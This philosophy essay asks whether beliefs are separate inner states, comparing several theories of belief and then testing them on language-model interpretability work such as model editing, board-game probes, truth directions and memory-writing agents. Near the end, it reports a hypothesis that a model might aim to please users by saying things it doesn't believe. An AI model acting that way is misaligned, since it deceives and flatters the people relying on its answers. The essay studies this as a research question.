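Even if belief can always be told apart from desire in principle, a particular person might not hold them in separate parts of the mind. Changes in the person's choices would be better evidence that they are separate. If Omar hears that rain is now unlikely, he may change his bets, leave his umbrella at home and hang out his washing. If he hears instead that the fair is cancelled, he may change his bets but will treat his umbrella and washing as before. This pattern is easy to explain if one part of him tracks the weather and another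 tracks what he wants. If his brain stored only a combined value for each option, it would have to revise each value separately, and would probably be slow to revise some of them. The pattern would not show that the part that tracks the weather is made up of individual beliefs, since that part could represent the weather as a map does.

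## What makes it true that someone believes something

If Omar keeps track of the weather with something like a map, he may have no separate inner state that is the belief that it will rain. He could still believe it will rain, depending on what believing requires. Representationalists say he must have a stored item with the content that it will rain. Dispositionalists say he must show a certain pattern in what he is inclined to do, think and feel. Interpretivists say that attributing the belief to him must be part of the best way to make sense of him. Measurement theorists say we use the sentence "Omar believes it will rain" to classify his inner state, much as we use a number to give the temperature of a bath. These views differ in how much they depend on the format of his inner states.

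### A stored item with the right content

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of mind probably accept the bulk of the representationalist picture. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2025), an opponent, describes a strict version that he associates with Jerry Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum. On this version, in standard cases, someone believes that P only if her mind contains a representation with the content P. Apart from rare or brief exceptions, the representation is either there or not. When she acts rationally, she does so because her mind has retrieved certain representations and not others with similar contents.

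If this is right, the traveller who relies on a sketch map does not believe that Cedar is 20 km from Alder, because no part of the sketch has only that content. At most she has one big belief, whose content is everything the sketch represents. The same is true of Henry if his memory of the kitchen works like a hologram.

Other representationalists are less strict. Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, counts any inner state that plays the right functional role as a belief, whatever format the brain stores it in. Moore points out that we may have to imagine walking a route before we can tell a stranger which turns to take. On this view the traveller can have beliefs, but they aren't separate inner states, because one sketch plays the role of all her beliefs about the towns.

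Even someone with inner sentences would fail the strict test for most of what she believes. Schwitzgebel's example is Cynthia, who believes that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. She also believes that the kitchen contains some inexpensive beer, that there are a few bottles where she would expect to find them, and many similar things. If these beliefs vary in nine respects, such as brand, price and location, with ten options for each, she has a billion beliefs about the beer. Storing even 1 per cent of them would take ten million sentences.

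Representationalists usually count beliefs that aren't stored as implicit beliefs. The usual test is whether the person could quickly derive them from what is stored, but Schwitzgebel thinks this counts too much as belief. A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3, so anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 isn't divisible by 3. But most of them don't believe it until they do the sum. He adds that there is no evidence for a sharp division between stored and derived beliefs, and that it is hard to see how anyone could test for one.

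Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, had already suggested a test. Inference takes time, so someone who has stored only that there are eight planets should confirm this faster than she confirms that there are fewer than 127. They accept that speed can mislead, since recalling an old password may take longer than working out whether there are more atoms in the universe than presidents called Bush. The test is also limited because map readers answer some questions faster than others. The traveller can see at a glance that Birch is between the other two towns but has to measure the distance from Alder to Cedar, even though she has stored neither fact as a separate item.

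If the strict version is true, a person has a definite number of stored beliefs, even if nobody can count them, and each can be a cause. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, objects that there would have to be a fact about exactly which of Cynthia's beliefs about the beer caused her to go to the fridge. If it was her belief that there was Lucky Lager in the fridge door, it would seem wrong to say that she went because she believed there was beer in the fridge.

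A representationalist could borrow Lewis's view that to explain something is to give information about how it came about. Mentioning a belief that follows from the one Cynthia stored gives such information about why she went to the fridge. But it would also do so if a mental map of the kitchen had led her there. On this view, the truth of the everyday explanation is no evidence that she has stored any sentences.

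### A pattern of action, thought and feeling

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. We know almost nothing about what is inside his head, but it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. Dispositionalists think this is literally true if he has the right dispositions. As Schwitzgebel (2022) explains in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, to believe that the fridge contains beer, you need only have the dispositions typical of someone with that belief, such as to go to the fridge if you want a beer and to feel surprised if you find none.

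Earlier dispositionalists usually mentioned only behaviour, and critics objected that what people do also depends on their other beliefs and desires. Moore gives the example of Celeste, who has enough coffee for one cup and wants it for breakfast. When her guest asks for coffee, she says she has run out. Schwitzgebel can explain why she still believes she has some, because he includes dispositions to think and feel. Celeste may picture the jar, or tell herself there is just enough for the morning.

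For Schwitzgebel, these dispositions form a stereotype that a believer has to match well enough, but not perfectly, just as a plant can be a cactus even if it has leaves. Celeste doesn't match the stereotype perfectly, but her plans for breakfast excuse the mismatch. Schwitzgebel has no general rule for what counts as an excuse, but he points out that many scientific laws also hold only when other things are equal.

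The traveller matches the stereotype for believing that Cedar is 20 km from Alder. She would say so if asked, allow several hours for the walk, and be surprised to arrive after 5 km. A person whose memory worked like a hologram could match it too. But neither would have a definite number of beliefs, because there is no single right way to divide a person's dispositions into patterns. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares beliefs, on this view, to personality traits. A woman may be outgoing, talkative and fond of parties, with no fact about whether she has one trait or three.

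Schwitzgebel is neutral about format because he thinks cognitive science is too unsettled for philosophers to rely on any one account of how the mind is built. He said he would give up dispositionalism if researchers found the particular structure that people have when they believe their daughter is at school (Schwitzgebel 2016).

### Whether dispositions explain conduct

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that a disposition can't cause anything by itself. Just as a fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, a disposition to go to the fridge has no effect until a mental event, such as the activation of a representation, triggers it. A dispositionalist might answer that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that this can't be a single kind of brain state, because nobody has found one that corresponds to a particular belief. And if it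 is a representation, they think the theory is no longer really dispositionalist.

They also cite a card-sorting experiment by Jerome Bruner and colleagues (1956). People asked to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people asked to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, even though the two piles should contain the same cards. If people represent the task with inner sentences, the two negations in the harder instruction easily explain the difference. A dispositionalist can say that one group was disposed to sort slowly, but this only restates the result.

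Dispositionalists need to explain where dispositions come from. Schwitzgebel accepts that dispositions have underlying mechanisms, which may involve representations, but he denies that each belief must have its own representation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum overlook this possibility. The traveller's dispositions depend on a representation, her sketch map, but its content isn't just that Cedar is 20 km from Alder. So her belief can depend on a representation without being one. The card sorters are a special case, because they had just heard their instructions and may have been silently repeating them, including the negations.

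Inference is a harder case for dispositionalists. When someone infers from two of her beliefs that the train will be late, the two seem to combine to cause a third, but it is unclear how two patterns of disposition could do this. A dispositionalist can say that the causes were two passing thoughts, each expressing one of the beliefs. Her standing beliefs would then explain the inference only indirectly, by making her likely to have those thoughts.

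Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that dispositions can explain things in a weaker sense. For example, the fragility of glass helps us understand why nobody makes cars out of it. Jackson and Pettit's idea of a program explanation gives dispositionalists a stronger kind of explanation. If the traveller sets out early, her whole state causes her to do so, but her belief about the distance explains why, because almost any state that included this belief would have had the same effect.

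### When someone half believes

In Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, a man, Ben, reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. The next day he drives towards it and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. He does the same thing the day after. He also persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning, forgetting that his new route goes past the shop. Yet he would presumably say that the bridge is closed if anyone asked him.

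Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, calls cases like this "in-between", because it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that he lacks it. Dispositionalists should expect such cases, since someone can match only part of a stereotype. A strict representationalist has to say that Ben either has the belief or doesn't.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that he has the belief but fails to retrieve it while driving. On their view, a belief is either stored or not, but access to it comes in degrees, since it can be available to many mental systems or only a few, and easily or with difficulty. They concede that their theory often conflicts with our intuitions about who believes what, but they trust the science of belief more than those intuitions.

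Their account works well for Ben. It distinguishes him from someone who never took in the email, and it predicts that a note on his dashboard would help. But it works less well when the content of the belief is unclear. Stalnaker, developing an example of Dennett's, describes a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before she fully understands it. At some stage, Stalnaker thinks, she half believes it, because she can rule out only some of the possibilities in which her father isn't a doctor. She may know that he doesn't sell shoes but not that he isn't a nurse.

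The child can repeat the sentence whenever she likes, so her problem isn't access. A defender of inner sentences could say she is acquiring simpler beliefs one by one, such as that her father works in a hospital and that he treats sick people. If her mind worked more like a hologram, her picture of her father's work might instead gradually sharpen, without her adding any separate beliefs.

### The best interpretation

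Interpretivists also focus on patterns in behaviour, but they ask what someone would have to suppose to make sense of those patterns. Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on food. We could hardly predict this from physics or from what each of her organs is for, but we can easily predict it by supposing that she believes a hurricane may be coming and will act sensibly. Dennett calls this method the intentional stance. He thinks something has beliefs if its behaviour is hard to predict in other ways but this method predicts it fairly simply and accurately.

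Davidson imagines an interpreter who meets someone who speaks an unknown language and has to work out what she means, believes and wants all at once. In Davidson's view, a believer is anyone who could in principle be interpreted this way. Lewis's interpreter has a similar task with a man called Karl, but can also look inside Karl's head.

The traveller and a hologram-like Henry have beliefs on either account, as long as they behave and speak like other people, but neither of them has a definite number of beliefs. Dennett and Davidson think that incompatible interpretations of a person may be equally good, and if only one of those interpretations includes a certain belief, there may be no fact about whether the person has it.

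It is less clear that a belief could be a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs, as Dennett understands them, to the equator and centres of gravity. A lorry may tip over because its centre of gravity is too high, but the centre of gravity is not an extra object that pushes the lorry. Similarly, Heddy's belief can explain why she boarded up her windows, even if it isn't one of the items in her brain that made her arms move.

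Interpretivism may seem to make beliefs too easy to have. Dennett accepts that a sophisticated enough chess computer would have beliefs, such as that its opponent won't sacrifice a rook for a pawn. It is harder to accept that Frances Egan's robot, whose limbs Martian scientists move by remote control, has beliefs. An interpretivist could say that the beliefs that best explain the robot's behaviour belong to the Martians. An interpretivist could also require, as Lewis does, that a believer's behaviour result from her own inner state. This requirement excludes the robot but allows the inner state to have any format.

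### Belief sentences as measurements

When we measure things, we assign numbers to them so that certain relations between the numbers match relations between the things. With mass, for example, heavier objects get larger numbers, and the masses of two objects add up:

m(a and b together) = m(a) + m(b)

Other facts about the numbers don't correspond to anything in the objects. If a suitcase weighs 7 kg, the fact that 7 is prime isn't a fact about the suitcase. Water at 20°C is not twice as hot as water at 10°C, even though 20 is twice 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

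According to *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes*, several philosophers, including Stalnaker, Dennett and Davidson, began to argue in the late 1970s and early 1980s that belief sentences work like measurements. Robert Matthews has developed the idea in most detail, beginning with *The measure of mind* (Matthews 1994). When we say that a traveller believes Alder is west of Birch, we use a proposition to indicate which of many possible states she is in, much as we use the number 38 to indicate how warm a bath is. The sentence contains the names "Alder" and "Birch", but it doesn't follow that her inner state has a part for each town, just as the bath water doesn't have a part for each digit.

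Glauer (2015), in *The Semantic Reading of Propositionality and Its Relation to Cognitive-Representational Explanations*, concludes that we cannot infer anything about how the mind is organised from the structure of these sentences alone. The structure neither establishes nor rules out inner sentences, so the traveller might still turn out to have them. Similarly, if a bag of ten identical coins weighs 80 g, each coin weighs 8 g, but we have to look in the bag to find out that it contains coins.

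On this account, then, a person can have beliefs whether her mind resembles a list, a map or a hologram. Asking how many beliefs she has is like asking how many things are true of the bath's temperature. It is 38°C, above 37°C, above 36.5°C, and so on without end, but there is only one temperature. The account also makes sense of using beliefs to explain behaviour. When hot water cooks an egg, the number on the thermometer plays no part in the cooking, and we use it only to say how hot the water was. In the same way, the traveller's inner state makes her walk west, and we use a proposition to say which state it was. Glauer regards beliefs as real because the sentences we use to ascribe them stand for states that affect behaviour.

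When we introspect, we may notice the words we use to express a belief, not the standing belief itself. So someone who objects that we know from introspection that our beliefs are like sentences, whereas nobody thinks the temperature of a bath is like a number, may be mistaking the words for the belief.

Measurement theorists find it harder to explain exactly which relations between propositions match relations between inner states. The representation theorems of decision theory come closest to an answer, but they describe idealised people. Nobody has a comparable theorem for everyday belief sentences.

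Crane and Farkas (2022), in *Mental fact and mental fiction*, compare sentences that ascribe beliefs to scientific models. On their view, each person has a "Worldview", made up of all her dispositions to think, want and feel, and ascribing a single belief to her greatly simplifies that Worldview. Someone whose beliefs are all aspects of one map-like state has a Worldview as much as anyone else. But if belief sentences are only models, they may be useful without being exactly true.

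### The bone in the yard

Davidson thought that dogs have no beliefs. In his view, a belief gets its content from a rich network of other beliefs, and a dog's mental life is too simple for such a network. In his example, a dog barks up a tree that a squirrel has just climbed. People would naturally say the dog believes the squirrel is in the tree, but the dog may not know that trees have roots or need water.

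Stephen Stich's related argument in "Do Animals Have Beliefs?" (1979) is that we are comfortable ascribing a belief with a particular content only if we can assume that the believer's related beliefs are much like ours. A dog may seem to believe that there is a bone in the yard, but it has no idea that bones are parts of skeletons, so it is hard to say exactly what it believes.

Critics of Davidson reply that dogs know a good deal about trees, such as how they smell and how to mark territory with them. A person can also believe that boron is a chemical element and know very little else about it. Davidson also argued that nobody can have beliefs without understanding that beliefs can be false. But many psychologists think that children don't understand this until they are at least three, and it is implausible that two-year-olds believe nothing.

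It is still hard to find the right English sentence for what the dog believes, and map-like storage would help to explain why. Suppose we divide the yard into 100 squares, and the dog has narrowed the bone's location to four of them, next to the fence. "The bone is in the yard" would be true if the bone were in any of the 100, so it leaves out much of what the dog knows. To match even a small piece of the dog's map, we would have to describe where the four squares lie in relation to the kennel, the gate and the tree, and perhaps how each place smells. We would have no reason to call such a long description of part of the yard one belief.

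The sentence could be true without being an exact match. In the possible-worlds model, the dog believes that the thing it buried is in the yard if the thing is there in every possibility the dog leaves open. This condition is met, because all four squares are in the yard. The word "bone" is a bigger problem. If the dog doesn't distinguish a bone from a rubber toy with the same smell, it leaves open some possibilities in which the thing is made of rubber, so strictly speaking it doesn't believe that the thing is a bone.

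The difficulty of describing a dog's belief with the word "bone" is not evidence that dogs have inner maps. A dog with inner sentences might have an inner word for chewable things with a certain smell, and English has no such word. The extra detail about location is better evidence for maps, though a dog could also store that detail as a long list.

A strict representationalist would say that a dog believes its bone is in the yard only if the dog has stored something with exactly that meaning, and it probably hasn't. Moore considers a dog and a person who both go to the kitchen because they smell frying sausages. They probably store the information in different formats, and the person can infer far more from it. But Moore suggests we could still count them as having the same belief if we only want to explain why they both went to the kitchen.

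A dispositionalist could treat the dog that buried the bone as an in-between case, because it digs in the right place but never draws conclusions about yards. Dennett could ascribe the belief because doing so helps us predict where the dog will dig. For a measurement theorist, the English sentence may be the nearest match for the dog's state on a scale designed for people, just as a European shoe size may fall between two British ones.

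These views would also give different descriptions of a dog that learns something new. Suppose it watches its owner move the bone from the fence to the tree. If it now heads for the tree whether it starts from the kennel, the gate or the back door, it has corrected all three directions together, as moving one mark on a map would. But suppose it heads for the tree from the kennel and for the fence from the gate. A dispositionalist could say that it only partly believes the bone is by the tree, while a representationalist could say that it has fully stored the new location but still uses an old record when it starts from the gate.

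## Language models as a test case

Researchers can look inside large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whereas an observer who wants to know if a dog keeps one record of its bone or several has to watch where it digs. A language model takes in text and gives every possible next word a probability. A chatbot writes an answer by repeatedly choosing a likely word and adding it to the text. Researchers can read the numbers inside such a network, alter any of them, and start it again from the same state, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, but nobody can do this to a person.

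After training, a language model's weights stay the same across conversations, but it computes new activations for each text. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the weights would encode a network's standing attitudes and the activations would encode its occurrent ones. The difference matters because a model's passing judgements could be separate inner states even if its standing beliefs were not.

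### What a thought log would list

Chalmers wants to explain AI systems by their attitudes, such as beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. He calls this propositional interpretability. Knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough, because the concepts of killing and humans would be active whether the system was representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It also matters which attitude the system takes, since believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal.

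Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. In his example, a chess player's log records the goal of winning, the judgement (with 0.8 confidence) that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. No log could list every attitude, because a system that believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. Chalmers suggests logging only active attitudes, or only the most significant ones, or letting people search for those that interest them.

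None of this requires separate beliefs, and Chalmers says it doesn't require a language of thought. If a mouse has a map-like representation of places, he counts that representation as a "generalized propositional attitude" because its content can be true or false. He would specify the content as a set of possible worlds or perhaps as a spatial structure.

Suppose a system keeps its information about three towns, Alder, Birch and Cedar, on a sketch map. One log might have a single entry, a copy of the map. Another might list the three distances between the towns, and another the 32 propositions about their order. All of these logs could be accurate, so the length of a log doesn't show how many parts the system's state has.

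Chalmers would like to make two additions, both more demanding. "Mechanism logging" would record which internal mechanism is responsible for each attitude. Every entry would list the same mechanism for the system with the sketch map, but could list a different one for a system with a list of sentences. "Reason logging" would show which attitudes led to which others. The system with the map could have such a log only if it used the map selectively, like the traveller who caught a man lying by measuring one distance but not the other.

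To make such logs, researchers would need to know whether they can change one item in a network without changing the rest, and whether one item can be active while the rest are inactive.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tried to find where the language model GPT-J represents the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Chalmers describes their method, called causal tracing. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model continued with "Paris". The researchers corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced "Paris". They then restored the original activations in one part of the network at a time to see which brought "Paris" back. Restoring activations in the last layer before the output had the largest effect, as one would expect, followed by restoring certain activations in a middle layer.

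Researchers can then adjust this middle layer so that the model tends to produce "Rome". The edited model generates both the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and advice to fly to Rome for people who want to see the tower.

If the edit had simply replaced one belief with another, the model should give the new answer however someone words the question and still put the Louvre in Paris. But given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model does not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers adds that the method seems sensitive to words rather than concepts, since the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

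This result fits neither a map nor a list very well. If someone moved the tower's mark to Rome on a map, a reader who looked at Rome would find it there. A reader could also answer both questions from the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", if she thought to consult it. The edited model is more like Jack, who could say at once who Beatrice Ogden was but struggled to name the person in apartment 23-H.

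The two-weight memory for train platforms suggests an explanation. It outputs 3 when given the key for Alder, but it can't output Alder when given 3. If the model's middle layer works similarly, the edit changed what the model retrieves for the Eiffel Tower but not what it retrieves for Rome. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention a similar asymmetry that Berglund and colleagues found and called the "reversal curse", in which models that learn "A is B" may fail to learn "B is A". So the part researchers can change separately may be something narrower than a belief, such as a link from one cue to one answer.

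Causal tracing doesn't show that the original fact had its own carrier. The activations in the middle layer may include much of what the model has retrieved about the tower, such as its height and who built it. If so, restoring them would bring back "Paris" along with everything else. Similarly, Lewis's snippet of street map shows more than the fact that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy.

One successful edit also doesn't show that other facts stay fixed. Other Parisian landmarks probably have similar keys, so it would make sense to check whether the edit also changed the model's outputs about them.

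It isn't clear what a perfect edit would do. The Eiffel Tower was built for the Paris exhibition of 1889. If it is in Rome, perhaps the exhibition took place in Rome, or the tower was built in a different city from the exhibition, or somebody has moved it since. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" doesn't settle which. Sam had the same difficulty deciding whether to move the oasis along with the peak. So it may not be a mistake if an edited model still places the exhibition in Paris.

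### Sixty-four squares

Work on the board game Othello provides better evidence of a network changing one item at a time. Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves, such as F5, D6 and C3, without describing the rules or the board. It learned to propose legal moves. To find out how, they used probes, which are small separate models that learn to predict something from a network's activations alone. These predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

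A probe can succeed by using information that the network itself doesn't use. The activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules could have worked out the board from that. So the researchers altered the activations, replacing the pattern for a black piece on a certain square with the pattern for a white one. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This also worked for boards that no legal game can produce. Those boards never appeared in training, so the network can't have relied only on memorized whole positions.

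The network therefore passes the test of changing one item alone. We should expect this if its record of the board is like a map with a grid, since "There is a white piece on e4" is a complete proposition about one square. But the record consists of activations, so it is more like what a player has in mind during a game than like a standing belief. The experiment also reveals little about whether an item can be idle. The network gives a probability to every possible move at once, so most of the board probably affects its output every time.

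The items may not be propositions about colour, either. Friedman and Duede (2026) note in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the results are very different if researchers classify the squares by whose turn it is instead of as black or white. Suppose the network records whether each piece belongs to the player about to move. Its record for e4 then changes after every move, even if the piece on e4 stays black. Researchers could always work out from the record that e4 was black, but they would find no lasting item with that content.

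### Looking for a mark of truth

Researchers can train a probe for each square because they know what is on the board. To study a model's beliefs more generally, several teams have looked for a pattern of activation that marks any statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for such a pattern to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

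- Accuracy. Most of the statements that the pattern marks as true should be true, at least on subjects the model ought to know about. Otherwise the model's beliefs could hardly explain its success.
- Coherence. The marks should be roughly consistent and should not depend on wording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same mark.
- Uniformity. The same pattern should mark truth whether a statement is about cities, numbers or job applicants.
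- Use. The model should rely on the pattern to produce its output, so it should generally do worse if someone reverses the marks.

Accuracy is not enough because researchers can test it only on settled facts. Most Westerners may believe nearly all of those facts, so the test may not distinguish truth from common Western belief. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not mark both "It is even" and "It is odd" as true. However, many properties other than truth are also coherent.

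Azaria and Mitchell trained probes only for accuracy, on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes did well, but none of the statements contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is about as good as guessing. This happened even when they trained the probes on some other negated statements.

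To see how a probe can fail in this way, suppose a network's activations include two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is the same except that its sign is reversed for negated statements, so it shows roughly whether the things mentioned go together.

| Statement | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
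| Penguins can fly | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penguins cannot fly | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A probe that reads the sum of the two numbers is right about every statement without a negation, but it can't tell true negated statements from false ones. A probe that reads only the second number gets all the negated statements wrong. A training set without negations gives no reason to choose the first number over the second or the sum.

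Later results are more encouraging. Researchers often look for a "truth direction", which is a weighted sum of activations that is high for true statements and low for false ones. Friedman and Duede report that Marks and Tegmark found evidence of one in sufficiently large models. It carried over from one set of statements to another, and the researchers could change whether a model treated a statement as true by altering activations. Herrmann and Levinstein nevertheless take some of these results as weak evidence against uniformity, since the direction seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Bürger and colleagues have since argued that there are two directions. One is a general truth direction that extends to new topics, and the other depends on whether the statement is negated, like the second number in the table. This would explain why some probes work on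 positive statements and fail on negative ones.

But none of the four conditions requires separate beliefs. If the traveller with the sketch map hears "Cedar is 20 km from Alder", she can measure the distance and nod. Her nods can be accurate and consistent, she can nod in the same way whatever the topic, and she can act accordingly. The nods show that she can judge statements one at a time, but not how she stores the information she uses to judge them. A truth direction may be the network's equivalent of a nod. Network A also gave each statement a score for truth, and this didn't settle whether it had separate beliefs.

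Altering the activations for one statement is better evidence that a single judgement can have effects by itself, but in Marks and Tegmark's experiment the statement is part of the text the model is reading. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a harder case, in which someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers could reverse the model's mark for "Umbrellas help keep people dry", it might recommend the newspaper. But that sentence is not in the question, so there may be no activations for it to reverse. If researchers found some, they would have evidence that an unstated belief can act by itself, as in the stories about Alice and Clouseau.

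Another method, the sparse autoencoder, doesn't require anyone to supply a statement. It is a network that learns to redescribe another network's activations so that only a few units are active at once. In a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues used one with 34 million units, of which only around 100 were active at a time. The original activations were probably about 10,000 numbers, by Chalmers's rough figure. One unit was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified the corresponding activity in Claude, it began to mention the bridge constantly. So a concept can be active while millions of others are idle, even if the network spreads them all over a much smaller set of shared numbers.

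Finding active units for concepts does not establish that a model has a belief, because the units for Australia and for heat might both be active whether the model was representing that Australia is hot or only the question of whether it is. Feng and colleagues (2024) used probes to detect whole propositions. The probes first found the names and countries mentioned in a text and then detected which name the model had linked to which country, giving results such as "Greg lives in Italy". This looks like a proposition made of reusable parts, as defenders of inner words would expect. But the model had just read this information in the text, so the result is not evidence that its weights store standing beliefs one by one.

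### Starting from behaviour

In *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025), Cappelen and Dever think we can tell that a language model has beliefs without using probes. They start from the observation that if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. Answering correctly is good evidence of knowing the answer, and knowledge and action are good evidence of further beliefs, goals and plans. They add that people are remarkably good at telling what has a mind, since they hardly ever attribute beliefs to things like pavements.

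Some philosophers object that a machine could behave just like a person and have no mind. Cappelen and Dever reply that they treat behaviour as evidence of a mind, not as what it is to have one. Evidence can be good without being conclusive, just as Jones is a good suspect if he is standing over a corpse with a knife, even though he might be innocent.

The reply is fair, but our good record at detecting minds may not extend to language models. Until recently, almost everything that answered questions was a person. Language models learn from human writing, so they could produce many of the signs we rely on whether or not they had minds. In any case, the argument is about which attitudes a model has. A model that stored its information as something like a map could name the capital of France just as well as one that stored it as a list.

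Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. In the 2026 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have stable dispositions to act. Coding agents, which plan and carry out long programming tasks, seem to have beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the job. Yet a slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently.

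They suggest two explanations for this instability. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, which would be an extreme form of fragmentation. Or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursue it by saying things it doesn't believe.

Friedman and Duede argue that a model's behaviour has to guide research on its insides. They borrow an example from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. They object mainly that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating a claim as good enough to act on whether or not one believes it. The man who went along with the description of a thief's "gold" tooth accepted it in this sense. A model's acceptances would influence its output and be fairly coherent, so they could meet much the same conditions as beliefs. To tell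 the two apart, researchers have to vary the situation. A belief should respond to evidence but not to a change in the practical stakes alone, while an acceptance may change with the stakes. Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompts, the training, the tools a model can use, and how much of the conversation it can see.

This advice also applies to researchers who want to know whether beliefs are separate, because they need to find out which answers change together. But behaviour alone would not settle the question, since someone who draws quick inferences from a list may give the same answers as someone who reads them off a map. Researchers can change one thing inside a language model and then ask it a hundred questions, though even two were informative after the Eiffel Tower edit.

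Friedman and Duede also discuss an example from Williams about whether models have intentions. A model writing a rhyming couplet seemed to have settled on "hat" as the last word, but "cat" also influenced how it completed the line. Williams concludes that the model wasn't committed to "hat" in the way a person is committed to an intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind and carry out plan A in ways that leave plan B open. Whoever is right, both possible endings influenced the line, and researchers could still tell them apart, which nobody could do with Alice's two desires if she simply acted on their total.

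A more radical doubt is that there may be no correct log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues for this on the interpretivist ground that incompatible interpretations may be equally good. A thought log's contents would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or find stricter constraints on interpretation.

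Omar's bets on the weather show that this can happen when an interpreter has only choices as evidence. Looking inside a network may exclude some interpretations, though it won't help if the theory of what makes a state a belief is incomplete. A system with a sketch map could have several logs for a different reason. A log of its distances and a log of its coordinates would both be true, because they describe one state in different ways. The rival interpretations of Omar can't both be true, since he can't be both 50 per cent and 80 per cent confident of rain.

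### Agents that write their memories down

Chalmers thinks it isn't obvious how to extend probing from belief-like states to goals. In some systems, however, anyone can read both. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans in English. Their main example comes from Park and colleagues (2023), who put a group of them in a simulated town called Smallville.

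Each agent in Smallville begins with a short written description of its job, relationships and goals. A program adds everything the agent observes to a "memory stream", one sentence at a time. The language model, a version of GPT-3.5, rates the importance of these memories and helps select the relevant ones. From time to time it adds general conclusions about the agent's values and relationships, and it writes a detailed plan for each day. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their suggestions.

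Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an agent of this kind has beliefs and desires on most leading theories. It behaves as a believer would, and its behaviour makes little sense unless it wants to hold a party. It also seems to meet Fodor's conditions, since it stores sentences that have content and influence what it does. They conclude that its language of thought is English. The main exception is a theory like Schwitzgebel's, which counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief. An agent without consciousness would at most be an in-between case of believing on that theory.

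The memory stream passes both tests of separability by design, whatever the underlying network is like. Someone could delete the sentence about the party without changing any other sentence. When the program selects a few memories for the language model to read, the others don't affect its response.

However, the agent's beliefs are less separate than its sentences. Suppose it records that Ani is coming to the party and then plans to buy an extra cake. If someone deletes the sentence about Ani, the plan remains, and the model may infer from it that another guest is expected. The agent also relies on much that isn't written in its files, such as the fact that parties need guests. This knowledge comes from the language model's weights, which may or may not store it as a separate item.

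Knowing which memories were selected doesn't always show which one an agent acted on, either. Suppose that Alice is a language agent, and the program selects two sentences that record her reasons for going to the office, one about her e-mail and one about her assistant. She then goes to the office. Researchers could delete one sentence and run the model again from the same state, which they could never do with a human. But if either reason is enough on its own, she will go whichever sentence they delete. To find out whether she went for the e-mail, for her assistant or for both, they would have to examine how the network processed the two sentences.
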